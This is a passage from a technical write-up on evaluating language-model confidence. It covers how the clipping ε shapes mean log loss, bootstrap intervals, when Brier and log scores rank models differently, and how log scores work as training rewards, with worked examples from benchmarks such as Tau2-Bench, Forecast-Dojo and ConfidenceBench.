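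The clustering of key errors on hard questions protects a model whose confidence follows difficulty, because the model states 100% mainly where the key is reliable. In this example, a model that states 100% only on easy questions, and is right each time, is never marked wrong at 100% confidence. A model that states 100% on every question is marked wrong on 20 of them, even if it knows every answer.

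## How few items can decide the average?

On a test of 1,000 items, ten items on which the model is certain but wrong can account for more than half of the mean log loss or about an eighth of it, depending on the ε the evaluator chose for clipping. The mean therefore depends on ε as well as on the model. When such errors are rare, the mean is also hard to estimate, because a short test may contain none.

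### The mean as a function of ε

Suppose a model makes k certain errors on a test of n items. Under clipping, each costs ln(1/ε). Let S be the total log loss of the other n − k items, and let ε be small enough that clipping hardly changes them. The mean log loss is then

M(ε) = S/n + (k/n) ln(1/ε).

Each tenfold cut in ε adds 2.30·k/n nats to the mean, so the mean grows without limit as ε approaches zero. Without errors made with full confidence, it would approach S/n instead, and the choice of ε would hardly matter.

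The table shows the effect for 990 ordinary items with an average log loss of 0.30 nats and 10 errors made with complete certainty. The ordinary items have stated confidences between 1% and 99%, so clipping does not change their scores.

| ε | Loss per certain error (nats) | Mean log loss | Share from the ten certain errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.343 | 13% |
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.366 | 19% |
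| 10⁻⁶ | 13.8 | 0.435 | 32% |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 34.5 | 0.642 | 54% |

If the ordinary items have an average Brier score of 0.09, their scores total 89.1, and the ten certain errors add 10. The errors then make up 10% of the total, and no setting can change that share.

Evaluators have a lot of freedom in choosing ε. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026), a study of written and token-based confidence in models that process images and text, uses 10⁻⁶ by default and gives a practical range of 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴. Within that range, the mean in this example varies from 0.389 to 0.481 nats.

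If an evaluator publishes the mean for the same answers at two values of ε, readers can recover k/n by dividing the difference between the means by the difference in ln(1/ε). For the first and last rows of the table, this gives 0.299/29.9 = 0.01, or one certain error per hundred items.

### Tests that miss the errors

Suppose a model makes errors at 0% or 100% confidence on one item in 1,000, independently across items. A 500-item test then contains no such errors about 61% of the time, exactly one 30% of the time, and two or more 9% of the time. With ε = 10⁻¹⁵, each one adds 0.069 nats to the test's mean loss. These errors contribute 0.035 nats to the model's expected loss, but a single test of this length can only measure that contribution as 0, 0.069, 0.138 or a higher multiple of 0.069.

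If a model makes errors with full confidence at a rate r and each adds a penalty of L nats, the standard error of their contribution to the mean over n items is about L√(r/n). When r is one in 1,000, reducing this standard error to 0.01 nats takes about 12,000 items at ε = 10⁻¹⁵, 1,900 at ε = 10⁻⁶ and 210 at ε = 0.01. The required number of items grows with the square of the penalty, so a very small ε makes the mean score on a benchmark of a few hundred questions much less precise.

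### What resampling can and can't reveal

Researchers often use the bootstrap to put an interval around a mean score. They draw n items at random from the test, allowing repeats, compute the mean of this resample, and repeat this many times. The simplest version uses the range of the middle 95% of these means as the interval. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) uses 2,000 resamples of whole questions, keeping the five forecasts for each question together. This matters because a model that is wrong at 100% on one forecast may well repeat the mistake on the other four.

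If a test contains no certain error, neither does any bootstrap resample of it. Suppose a model makes certain errors at a rate of one in 1,000, and on all other items it states 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time. With ε = 10⁻¹⁵, its expected log loss is 0.359 nats. A 500-item test without a certain error gives a mean of about 0.325, with a typical 95% bootstrap interval from 0.27 to 0.38. Most 500-item tests of this model contain no certain error, and only about 79% of the intervals from those tests include the true value.

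If the test contains exactly one error made at 0% or 100% confidence, about 37% of resamples omit it, 37% include it once, 18% include it twice and 8% include it three or more times. The resampled means therefore cluster around values about 0.07 nats apart. In the same example, a typical interval now runs from 0.28 to 0.56. This one error raises the upper end by 0.18 nats, because that end comes from resamples that include it at least three times. Drawing 20,000 resamples instead of 2,000 would only estimate the same clustered distribution more accurately.

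Statisticians have found similar problems in other skewed data. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) warns that the percentile interval described above is too narrow in small samples and not asymmetrical enough for skewed data. *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation* (2024) estimates probabilities of about one in 100,000. For heavy-tailed data, bootstrap intervals missed the true value far too often at any sample size below ten million.

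A more refined bootstrap doesn't necessarily help. *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean* (2025) rules out one popular refinement, the BCa interval, for general use on small samples, partly because it can't extend beyond the range of the observed values. The same study finds that for one very skewed distribution, the methods with the best coverage could leave observations out of a resample. So it isn't a defect in itself that 37% of resamples leave out the certain error. The more serious problem is that resampling can't produce a kind of error that the test happened to miss.

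An evaluator can avoid part of this problem by separately estimating the rate of certain errors, meaning items where the model was certain and wrong. Each item either is a certain error or isn't, so the interval methods used for accuracy also work for this rate. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, compared these methods on thousands of simulated small tests. The usual interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time on tests of 100 items, rather than the intended 95%. It also shrinks to zero width when every item has the same outcome, as on a test with no certain errors. The bootstrap performed poorly too. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, a standard formula that keeps a sensible width in such cases.

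If a model makes no errors at 0% or 100% confidence in 500 items, the 95% Wilson interval for the rate of such errors runs from 0% to 0.76%. Multiplying the upper limit by the penalty for one error gives the average penalty the test could have missed, which is about 0.26 nats at ε = 10⁻¹⁵ and 0.035 at ε = 0.01. These limits are approximate, and the simulations drew true accuracies evenly from 0% to 100%, so few of them involved rates near one in 1,000.

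### The Tau2-Bench experiment

The largest measured gap discussed so far, on Tau2-Bench, depends heavily on ε, but it doesn't come from a handful of items. Raghu and colleagues had Gemma 4 31B act as a customer-service agent on 90 tasks from airlines, shops and telecom companies. Of 278 runs, 201 ended in a clear success or failure, and 44.3% of those were successes. The researchers scored the agent's stated chance of success at every step of these runs, weighted earlier steps more heavily, and clipped at ε = 10⁻⁶.

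For the recalibration, they used Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve. They fitted one curve on each half of the runs and applied it to the other half. On average, 0.90 became 0.33, 0.95 became 0.34 and 1.00 became 0.47.

| Confidence | Mean log loss | Mean Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 6.351 | 0.543 | 0.623 |
| Recalibrated | 0.679 | 0.243 | 0.611 |
| Base-rate reference | 0.687 | 0.247 | 0.500 |

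Recalibration improved the log loss by 5.67 nats, about 43 times the bootstrap standard error of the change. AUROC changed by about 0.01, or 0.3 standard errors.

When the agent claimed to be certain of success on a step of a run that failed, the penalty was 13.8 nats. Given the mean penalty, these steps can have had at most 46% of the total weight. Failed runs had 55.7% of it. If the agent stated at most 99% on every other step of those runs, the steps with claimed certainty had at least about 41%. The Brier score is consistent with a share of about 43%, or roughly three quarters of the weight in failed runs.

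There are so many certain errors that bootstrap resamples reliably include them, but the bootstrap standard error doesn't reflect the choice of ε. Raising ε from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ would shrink the gain from recalibration by about 1 nat, more than seven standard errors. At ε = 10⁻¹⁵, the gap to the base-rate reference would be about 14.6 nats instead of 5.66. At ε = 0.01, even stating 100% at every step would be only 1.88 nats worse than the reference at the agent's success rate, and the estimated gap for the actual figures is about 1.7 nats.

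Even so, the agent was far too confident by any of these measures. It stated 90% or more on most steps and succeeded less than half the time. Its log loss would be worse than the reference even at ε = 0.05, and its Brier score is more than double the reference score. An operator who let the agent proceed whenever it stated at least 90% would have stopped few of the runs that failed. AUROC doesn't measure this kind of overconfidence.

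Recalibration corrected the scale of the stated probabilities but added almost no information, since stating 44.3% at every step would have achieved all but 0.008 nats of the gain. Raghu and colleagues also tried a formula that uses no outcomes. It replaces each stated probability x with 0.4 + 0.2x, so 0.90 becomes 0.58 and 1.00 becomes 0.60. If all the stated figures were between 0.90 and 1.00, this would reduce the mean log loss to about 0.73 nats. Most of the 5.67 nats therefore came from removing figures at or near 100%, which requires no knowledge of when the agent succeeds.

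The same model made fewer errors while stating complete certainty on two question-answering tests, StrategyQA, which has yes/no questions, and HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several pages. The last column gives the largest share of the weight that these errors could have carried, calculated from the mean log loss.

| Test | Success rate | Log loss, stated | Log loss, reference | Brier, stated | Brier, reference | Certain errors, at most |
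|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 84.2% | 0.569 | 0.436 | 0.178 | 0.133 | 4% |
| HotpotQA | 58.3% | 2.642 | 0.679 | 0.356 | 0.243 | 19% |
| Tau2-Bench | 44.3% | 6.351 | 0.687 | 0.543 | 0.247 | 46% |

The Brier score and log loss are both worse than the reference on all three tests. On StrategyQA, each is about 1.3 times the reference. On Tau2-Bench, the Brier score is 2.2 times the reference and the log loss is 9.2 times. The log loss ratio would change with ε.

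Token probabilities don't always avoid the problem, because a model can assign near-certain probability to its next words even when it is unlikely to solve the task. When Raghu and colleagues used the average probability of the tokens in the agent's chosen action as its confidence on Tau2-Bench, the mean log loss was 4.71 nats. That is about 8.5 nats per failure, the penalty for failing after stating 99.98% confidence.

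The 201 runs came from 90 tasks, so they aren't independent. Resampling runs instead of tasks would make the standard errors too small, but even if they were doubled, the change in log loss would still be more than 20 standard errors from zero. All the results come from one model and one way of prompting it, so they don't show how often other agents claim certainty.

### Finding the items that matter

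An evaluator can check how concentrated the loss is by calculating the share of total log loss that comes from the worst 1% of items. In the example with 990 ordinary items and 10 certain errors, this share is 54% at ε = 10⁻¹⁵ and 13% at ε = 0.01.

*Evolving with Open Worlds* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar figure for forecasts of real-world events. It gives the average log loss over the worst 10% of questions alongside the overall mean, because the mean can hide very large losses on single questions. Multiplying this tail average by 0.1 and dividing by the overall mean gives the share of the total loss that comes from the worst tenth. A tenth of the questions is too broad a group when certain errors are rare. In the example, it would mix the 10 certain errors with 90 ordinary items.

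A few wrong answers can supply a high share of the total loss even when a model is perfectly calibrated. If such a model states 99% on 1,000 questions and gets 990 right, its ten wrong answers supply 82% of its log loss and 99% of its Brier score, because each confident correct answer adds very little under either rule. The evaluator should compare the observed share with the share a calibrated model would have if it stated the same confidences, and check whether the observed share changes with ε. In the example above, the share is the same at every ε of 0.01 or below.

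Leave-one-out means show the influence of individual items. Removing an item with loss ℓ from a test with mean M changes the mean by

(M − ℓ)/(n − 1).

In the earlier example at ε = 10⁻¹⁵, removing one certain error lowers the mean by 0.034 nats, while removing an item with a loss of 0.30 raises it by 0.0003. All ten certain errors together account for 0.34 nats of the mean. Removing items one at a time doesn't show this combined effect, so the evaluator should also remove the worst items as a group.

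In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to rankings based on votes between pairs of models. They use an approximation to find the most influential votes, remove them and recompute the ranking. Removing 0.003% of the votes changed the top model on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. Finding the most influential items in a mean log loss requires no approximation, because they are the items with the largest losses. A vote can't carry an unlimited penalty, so the result also shows that a ranking can be unstable even with a bounded score when the leading models are close.

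The most informative check for errors made at 0% or 100% confidence is a plot of the mean penalty against ln(1/ε). If the model states whole percentages, the plot is almost exactly a straight line for ε below 0.01, and its slope is the rate of these errors. The slope is 0.01 in the example, about 0.43 for the agent on Tau2-Bench and zero for the calibrated model that always states 99%. A flat line means the choice of ε doesn't matter on this test, though a longer test might still contain such errors. The lines for two models can cross, and then the choice of ε determines which model has the better log score.

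*Likelihood scoring for continuations of mathematical text* (2026) similarly checks scores based on token probabilities. It recalculates its results after capping the loss per token at 2 or 3 nats, or replacing the loss with its square root or ln(1 + loss). The models and settings it compares keep the same order under all four versions. For written confidences, only the caps would work without a separate choice of ε, because the square root and the logarithm of an infinite loss are still infinite.

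Evaluators can also count confident errors directly. *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples* (2018), which tests image classifiers among other models, introduces a measure of these errors called E99 and reports it with log loss and a form of the Brier score. A count of errors made at 0% or 100% confidence doesn't depend on ε and shows how many items decide the average. Ten such errors in 1,000 items and one in 100 give the same slope, but the 95% Wilson interval for the error rate is 0.5% to 1.8% in the first case and 0.2% to 5.4% in the second.

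## When do the Brier score and the log score rank models differently?

On a single yes/no item, the Brier score and the log score always rank two models the same way, because both penalties fall as the probability given to the true outcome rises. Their averages over many items can rank the models differently, because the log score penalizes a very large error much more heavily, relative to a small one, than the Brier score does. A model that is usually closer to the truth but occasionally far off can therefore have the better mean Brier score and the worse mean log loss.

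### One wrong answer at 100%

Suppose models A and B answer the same 100 questions and each gets 94 right. Model A states 100% confidence on 90 questions and gets 89 of them right. It states 50% on the other ten and gets five right. Model B states 90% on every question.

A's wrong answer at 100% has a Brier penalty of 1, and its ten answers at 50% have a penalty of 0.25 each. The total is 3.5, so the mean is 0.035. B's total is 94 × 0.01 + 6 × 0.81 = 5.80, for a mean of 0.058, which puts A well ahead on the Brier score.

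Under the log score, A's ten answers at 50% add 6.93 nats, and the error it made with certainty adds ln(1/ε). B's total is 94 × 0.105 + 6 × 2.303 = 23.72 nats, whatever the value of ε.

| ε | A's mean log loss | B's mean log loss | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.139 | 0.237 | A |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.207 | 0.237 | A |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.230 | 0.237 | A |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.415 | 0.237 | B |

The order changes where 6.93 + ln(1/ε) = 23.72, which gives an ε of about 5 × 10⁻⁸. By default, scikit-learn sets ε to the machine precision of the number format, which is above this value for 32-bit numbers and below it for 64-bit numbers. With the same confidences, A's mean log loss is 0.229 if the evaluator stores them as 32-bit numbers, which puts A ahead, and 0.430 if they are stored as 64-bit numbers, which puts B ahead.

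All of this depends on one item. If A's wrong answer at 100% confidence had been right, A's mean log loss would have been 0.07 at any ε of 10⁻⁶ or below. A single mistake in the answer key could therefore decide which model has the better log score.

### Disagreement without a certain error

The two scores can also rank models differently when no model states 0% or 100%. Suppose two models are each right on 990 of 1,000 questions. One states 97% confidence on every question and the other states 99.9%. The table also includes 99%, the confidence that matches their accuracy.

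| Stated confidence | Mean Brier score | Mean log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 0.01030 | 0.0652 |
| 99% (honest) | 0.00990 | 0.0560 |
| 99.9% | 0.00998 | 0.0701 |

If a model has a 99% chance of being correct, stating 99.9% confidence gives a better expected Brier score than stating 97%, because 99.9% is 0.9 percentage points from the true figure and 97% is 2 points away. Even stating 100% gives a better expected Brier score than 97%. The expected log score is better for 97%, because it depends more on the ratio between the stated and actual chance of error. A model that states 99.9% understates its error rate by a factor of ten, while one that states 97% overstates it by a factor of three. Under the log score, no report above about 99.8% does better than 97%.

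The number of errors varies from test to test, even if both models have a true success rate of 99%. On 1,000 questions, stating 97% gives the better log loss if there are at least 9 errors, but the better Brier score only if there are at least 16. The scores therefore disagree when there are 9 to 15 errors, which happens about 62% of the time.

The two scores can also rank models differently when some events are rare. Paleka and colleagues point out that under the Brier score, no amount of skill on very rare events can make up for a failure to tell 40% chances from 60% chances. For an event with a 1% chance, replacing a constant forecast of 1% with perfect foresight improves the expected Brier score by 0.0099. Replacing a 50% forecast with the correct chance of 40% or 60% improves it by 0.01, slightly more. Under the log score, the same improvements are 0.056 and 0.020 nats, so foresight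 about the rare event improves the score nearly three times as much.

Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with 50 coin-flip questions and 50 questions about events with a 5% chance. One forecaster predicts all the rare events perfectly but states 50% on the coin flips, for a mean Brier score of 0.125. Another states 5% on every rare event but lowers the Brier score on the coin flips from 0.25 to 0.15, for a better mean of about 0.10. If the second forecaster is calibrated, it also has the better log score, but only narrowly, at 0.338 nats compared with 0.347.

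A small change to the example reverses that margin. Suppose the forecaster with skill on coin flips states either 80% or 20% on them and is calibrated, so its Brier score on those questions is 0.16. Its overall Brier score is still better, at 0.104 against 0.125, but its log loss is now slightly worse, at 0.349 against 0.347. Neither forecaster is overconfident. The two scores rank them differently because they give different weights to two kinds of knowledge.

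### When the two scores must agree

The Brier score and the log score both add up an operator's losses over all decision thresholds c, but they weight the thresholds differently. At threshold c, the operator's loss is c for accepting a wrong answer and 1 − c for checking a right one. If one model's loss is no higher than another's at every threshold, it can't have a worse score under either rule, or under any other proper rule that is a weighted sum of these losses.

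*Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) states that one forecast dominates another, or does at least as well under every such rule, if and only if its expected cost is no higher at any threshold. It proposes plotting each forecaster's cost against the threshold in a Murphy diagram, named after Murphy, who in 1977 distinguished three kinds of diagram based on the economic decisions that forecasts inform. Plotting the difference between two forecasters' costs can be clearer. *Murphy Diagrams* (2017) adapts this visual check to forecasts of expected shortfall, a measure of financial risk.

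For models A and B, the total costs over the 100 answers are as follows.

| Operator's threshold | Cost with A | Cost with B |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| 60% | 2.60 | 3.60 |
| 80% | 1.80 | 4.80 |
| 95% | 1.20 | 4.70 |
| 99% | 1.04 | 0.94 |
| 99.9% | 1.00 | 0.09 |

Below 50%, the operator accepts every answer from either model, so the costs are equal. Between 50% and 98.9%, A is cheaper because its stated confidences separate most of the wrong answers from the right ones. Above 98.9%, B is cheaper. The operator then checks all of B's answers but still accepts the wrong answer that A gave with 100% confidence, and needless checks cost little compared with errors.

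Under the log score's weights, A's lead at thresholds between 50% and 98.9% totals 11.3 nats over the whole test. B leads above 98.9%, and without clipping its lead has no upper limit. Beyond 99.9%, B's lead grows by more than 2.2 nats with each additional nine in the threshold, until clipping removes the remaining thresholds. It overtakes A's lead at a threshold where accepting a wrong answer is about 20 million times as bad as a needless check. Ranking B above A by the log score therefore relies on operators for whom that ratio is even higher. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, and those above 98.9% make up only about 1% of the scale.

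If A had written 98% wherever it wrote 100%, the operator would check all answers from both models at any threshold of 98% or more, so the costs there would be equal. A would cost less at thresholds between 50% and 98%, so it would dominate B, and every proper score would rank A ahead. A's Brier score would stay at about 0.035, but its log loss would fall to 0.126 nats for any ε of 0.02 or below, so the log-score ranking would no longer depend on ε.

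The Brier score and the log score can rank two models the same way even when the models' curves cross. A's and B's curves cross, but A does better on both scores at ε = 10⁻⁶. When two curves cross, though, some proper rules always give opposite rankings, because an evaluator can put nearly all the weight on either side of the crossing. Merkle and Steyvers compared a wide range of rules on forecasts of world events in *Choosing a Strictly Proper Scoring Rule* (2013) and found that the conclusions varied greatly. They noted that studies limited to a few popular rules often find that the choice of rule makes little difference.

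### Twelve models under both scores

*Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve language models on 230 events from the prediction market Polymarket. The models forecast each event on several past dates, using only information available by then. They forecast without tools, with tools for searching a news archive, and with those tools plus notes carried over from earlier dates. For each setting, the study reports a Brier score and the average difference between the model's log score and the market's. Because every model is compared with the same market, this difference ranks the models by log score, though it excludes forecasts without a market price.

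Most of the events had more than two possible outcomes, so the scores can also rank two forecasts of a single event differently. The log score depends only on the probability given to the outcome that happened. The Brier score, summed over all outcomes, also depends on how the forecaster divided the remaining probability. Suppose one forecast gives the true outcome 40% and the other two outcomes 30% each, while a second gives the true outcome 42% and the other two 58% and 0%. The second forecast has the better log loss (0.868 against 0.916) but the worse Brier score (0.673 against 0.540).

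The table shows each model's rank under the Brier score, followed by its rank under the log score.

| Model | No tools | Tools | Tools and notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4 / 4 | 4 / 4 | 5 / 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 / 6 | 5 / 5 | 4 / 4 |
| GLM-5 | 5 / 5 | 6 / 6 | 6 / 6 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 7 / 7 | 8 / 8 | 8 / 9 |
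| Kimi K2.5 | 9 / 9 | 7 / 7 | 9 / 8 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 6 / 8 | 9 / 9 | 7 / 7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 12 / 11 | 12 / 11 | 12 / 11 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 11 / 12 | 11 / 12 | 11 / 12 |

The Brier score and the log score rank only 7 of 198 model pairs differently, counting the 66 pairs among the twelve models in each of the three settings. Four of the seven pairs are models in the middle of the table with nearly equal scores. Without tools, for example, MiniMax M2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 differ by 0.004 in Brier score and 0.009 nats in log score, and each model's scores vary by about as much between runs.

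The other three disagreements all concern Nemotron 3 Super and gpt-oss-120b, and they are harder to dismiss. With tools but no notes, the two models' Brier scores are nearly tied (0.695 for Nemotron and 0.699 for gpt-oss-120b), but Nemotron's log score is worse by 0.149 nats, which is several times the variation between runs. Nemotron's log score is worse even though it picked the right outcome slightly more often in this setting (43.5% against 42.0%).

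A few very low probabilities could explain such a gap. On an event with two outcomes, assigning the true outcome a probability of 0.1% instead of 5% adds 3.9 nats to the log loss and 0.19 to this form of the Brier score, which runs from 0 to 2. If Nemotron did this on 4% of its forecasts, its mean log loss would rise by about 0.16 nats and its Brier score by less than 0.01. The gap would then also depend on any lower limit placed on probabilities before taking the logarithm.

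The handling of unusable forecasts could explain only part of why the two scores rank gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron differently. Ye and colleagues replace each unusable forecast with equal probabilities for all outcomes, which rules out a very large log loss. In the setting with tools but no notes, this rule protected gpt-oss-120b on 19.45% of its forecasts. But the scores also ranked the two models in opposite orders without tools, where gpt-oss-120b had few unusable forecasts and Nemotron had more.

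### Six versions of one model

*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* compares the model GPT-OSS-120B with five versions of it trained on different scoring rules. All six forecast 965 yes/no questions about news events, with probabilities clipped at ε = 0.001. The version trained on the log score has the best log loss, 0.513 nats, followed by the version trained on the Brier score at 0.519. Under the Brier score, the Brier-trained version is first at 0.1648 and the log-trained version is second at 0.1653. The other four rank in the same order under both scores.

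The differences between the top two versions are too small to show which is better. When the researchers retrained both from three random starting points, small differences in overall performance changed from run to run.

Even when a model has the same rank under both scores, its distance from the best model can differ greatly. A version trained on a rule that gives most weight to thresholds around 50% ranks fifth under both. Under the Brier score, it closes 61% of the gap between the untrained model, which ranks last, and the best version. Under the log score, it closes only 11%. The training therefore seems to have worked fairly well by the Brier score but hardly at all by the log score.

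There is little evidence of this kind. Both comparisons concern forecasts of events, not a model's confidence in its own answers, and one of them compares versions of a single model. Many evaluations report only one of the two scores or neither. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), which draws 3,000 yes/no questions from Polymarket, and *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which presents the forecasting benchmark Prophet Arena, use the Brier score. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* finds that written confidences are mostly near the ends of the scale, where the two scores differ most, but it evaluates them with a calibration error and AUROC.

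### ConfidenceBench has only half of the comparison

ConfidenceBench measures models' confidence in their own answers. ffrench-Constant and colleagues ran each of the 15 models three times and ranked them by Brier score. The last column adds the base-rate reference, calculated from each model's accuracy.

| Model | Brier score | Accuracy | Base-rate reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 | 76.0% | 0.182 |
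| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 | 82.7% | 0.143 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 0.117 | 76.6% | 0.179 |
| GPT-5 High | 0.121 | 75.8% | 0.183 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.131 | 72.1% | 0.201 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.133 | 70.5% | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Low | 0.141 | 74.9% | 0.188 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.145 | 69.0% | 0.214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.149 | 74.5% | 0.190 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.183 | 70.8% | 0.207 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.191 | 67.3% | 0.220 |
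| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.213 | 69.4% | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.227 | 60.6% | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.251 | 57.8% | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 | 55.3% | 0.247 |

The study reports no log loss. It keeps the questions private and doesn't publish the individual confidences, so nobody else can calculate one.

The Brier scores set a lower limit on log loss. On any single item, the log loss is at least 2.45 times the Brier score, and the ratio is lowest when the model gave the truth a probability of about 28%. A mean Brier score of 0.103 therefore implies a mean log loss of at least 0.25 nats. There is no upper limit, because one wrong answer stated with 100% confidence makes the mean infinite. Even if Claude Opus 4.6 stated only figures from 1% to 99%, its log loss could be as high as 0.54. Gemini 2.5 Pro, in twelfth place, could have a log loss as low as 0.53. Such extreme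 patterns of confidence are unlikely, but the published figures don't rule them out.

The log score might well separate the two leaders, which have the same Brier score to three decimal places. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview is more accurate, while Claude Opus 4.6's confidences improve more on its base-rate reference. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly underconfident in all four question categories, which tends to avoid large log penalties. In Sánchez's document test, Gemini-3.1-Pro stated 100% on most of its answers. If it did the same here, some of its wrong answers would have 100% confidence, and its log loss would depend on ε. This is a guess based on a different test with a different prompt, but the individual confidences would show whether it is right.

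The rule for scoring refusals would also matter more under the log score. GPT-5 Nano gave no usable answer in 18.7% of its responses. If each of these were scored as a guess at 25%, its log loss would be at most 1.39 nats, compared with 4.61 for a wrong answer to the same question at 99% confidence. The corresponding Brier scores are 0.56 and 0.98, so refusing would reduce the penalty much less.

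### Softening the log score

*Likelihood scoring for continuations of mathematical text* uses softened log scores, which show what happens to a ranking when large losses count for less. These scores apply to token probabilities, not stated confidence. A model reads part of a physics or mathematics paper and predicts the rest of an equation. A separate scoring model then assigns probabilities to the tokens of the true equation, once after reading the prediction and once, as a control, after reading an equally long piece of the preceding text. The prediction gets credit for raising the probability of the true tokens above the control.

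The test covers 1,363 equations and nine combinations of model and reasoning effort. The ordinary log score and every softened version rank these combinations in the same order, with either of two scoring models. The three GPT-5.5 settings that allow reasoning come first, followed by the two Claude Opus 4.7 settings, GPT-5.5 without reasoning, and the three GPT-5.4 nano settings.

The control text's rank, however, does change. With a cap of 2 nats, every model's predictions are more useful than the control. With a cap of 5 nats, only the GPT-5.4 nano setting with the least reasoning falls below the control, and only with one of the two scoring models. Under the ordinary log score, all three GPT-5.4 nano settings fall below it, so their predictions appear to do more harm than good.

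The change comes from a small number of tokens with very large losses. After a prediction has matched the true equation for several tokens, the scoring model assigns a higher probability to the match continuing, so the next difference receives a much larger penalty than it would have on its own. The scoring model penalizes a difference even when it isn't a mathematical mistake, such as when the paper has X + A + B and the prediction was X + B + A.

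In a small example from the same work, capping the loss reverses the ranking. The true text is again X + A + B, and the scoring model reads either a wrong prediction, X + Y, or a general sentence saying that some equations with sums will follow. Under the ordinary log score, the general sentence is better, with a mean loss of 1.95 nats per token against 3.24 for the wrong prediction. With losses capped at 2 nats, the wrong prediction is better, at 0.90 against 1.10. The wrong prediction helps with most tokens but fails badly on a few, as model A does with its 90 answers at 100%.

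## What happens when the log score is used as a training reward?

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes many responses, each response receives a numerical reward, and the training procedure makes responses with above-average rewards more likely. Reversing the sign of the log loss gives a reward of ln p for a right answer and ln(1 − p) for a wrong one, but the procedure fails when a penalty is infinite. Damani and colleagues, for example, sample 32 responses to each question and compare each reward with the average of the 32. If one response is wrong at 100% confidence, its reward and the average are both minus infinity. The other 31 responses are then infinitely better than average, and the difference between the wrong response's reward and the average is undefined.

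Clipping makes the reward finite, but a very small ε can still distort how each response compares with the average. Suppose two of the 32 responses are wrong at 100%, one is wrong at 90%, and 29 are right at 90%. With ε = 10⁻¹⁵, the average reward is −2.33 nats. The response that is wrong at 90% gets −2.30, slightly above average, so training makes it more likely. With ε = 0.001, the average is −0.60, and training correctly makes that response less likely.

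### Rewarding the confidence but not the answer

Bani-Harouni and colleagues clip the log score at ε = 0.001 and rescale it to run from −1 to 1. If the rescaling is linear, it doesn't change which report is best, and their confidence scale of 0 to 10 gives these rewards:

| Stated figure | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 9 | 0.97 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
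| 1 | 0.33 | 0.97 |
| 0 | −1.00 | 1.00 |

For a wrong answer, the step from confidence 9 to 10 takes up two thirds of the score's range. With ε = 10⁻¹⁵ it would take up 93%, leaving little of the range to distinguish the other confidence levels. The study's text describes clipping rather than a loss cap, but the two have almost the same effect on this coarse scale.

The model writes its answer first, and training affects only how it writes the confidence figure afterwards, so it can't raise its reward by choosing a different answer. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was right 63.1% of the time both before and after training.

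The next table shows the calibration results. The researchers trained one model on TriviaQA and also tested it on MedQA (medical exam questions) and CommonsenseQA without further training. They trained a separate model for QAMPARI, whose questions each have several right answers.

| Test | Calibration error before | After | AUROC before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.346 | 0.023 | 0.586 | 0.859 |
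| QAMPARI | 0.532 | 0.082 | 0.605 | 0.695 |
| MedQA | 0.448 | 0.115 | 0.508 | 0.665 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.282 | 0.293 | 0.543 | 0.639 |

Bani-Harouni and colleagues compared their method with nine others on TriviaQA. The closest competitor was a probe, a small separate network that estimates from the model's internal activity whether the answer is right. The probe had a slightly lower calibration error than the trained model (0.019) but a lower AUROC (0.817), and it did worse on both measures on MedQA. Training also helped four other models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, though two of them, both Qwen models, still had calibration errors of 0.13 and 0.15.

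The study trains on the log score but doesn't report log loss, Brier score, or how often the trained model writes 0 or 10. The model mostly wrote 8 or higher before training and used a wider range, including low values, afterwards. Writing 10 still earns the highest expected reward for any belief above 97.8%, so the reward gives no incentive to eliminate 10s entirely. The calibration error gives a rough limit on the harm. If it was calculated with the 10s in their own group, at most 2.3% of all TriviaQA answers were wrong and rated 10, and these would add at most 0.16 nats to the mean log loss at ε = 0.001.

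### Adding a point for a right answer

Holding the answer fixed means training can't improve it. Developers usually want training to make answers more accurate, and they commonly reward a right answer with one point and a wrong one with zero. Damani and colleagues note that this reward encourages confident guessing because it doesn't penalize wrong guesses. They therefore keep the point for a right answer and subtract the Brier score of the stated confidence.

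To see what this combination rewards, suppose the model is honest, so that p is both its stated confidence and its chance of being right. The expected reward is

p − [p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p²] = p − p(1 − p) = p².

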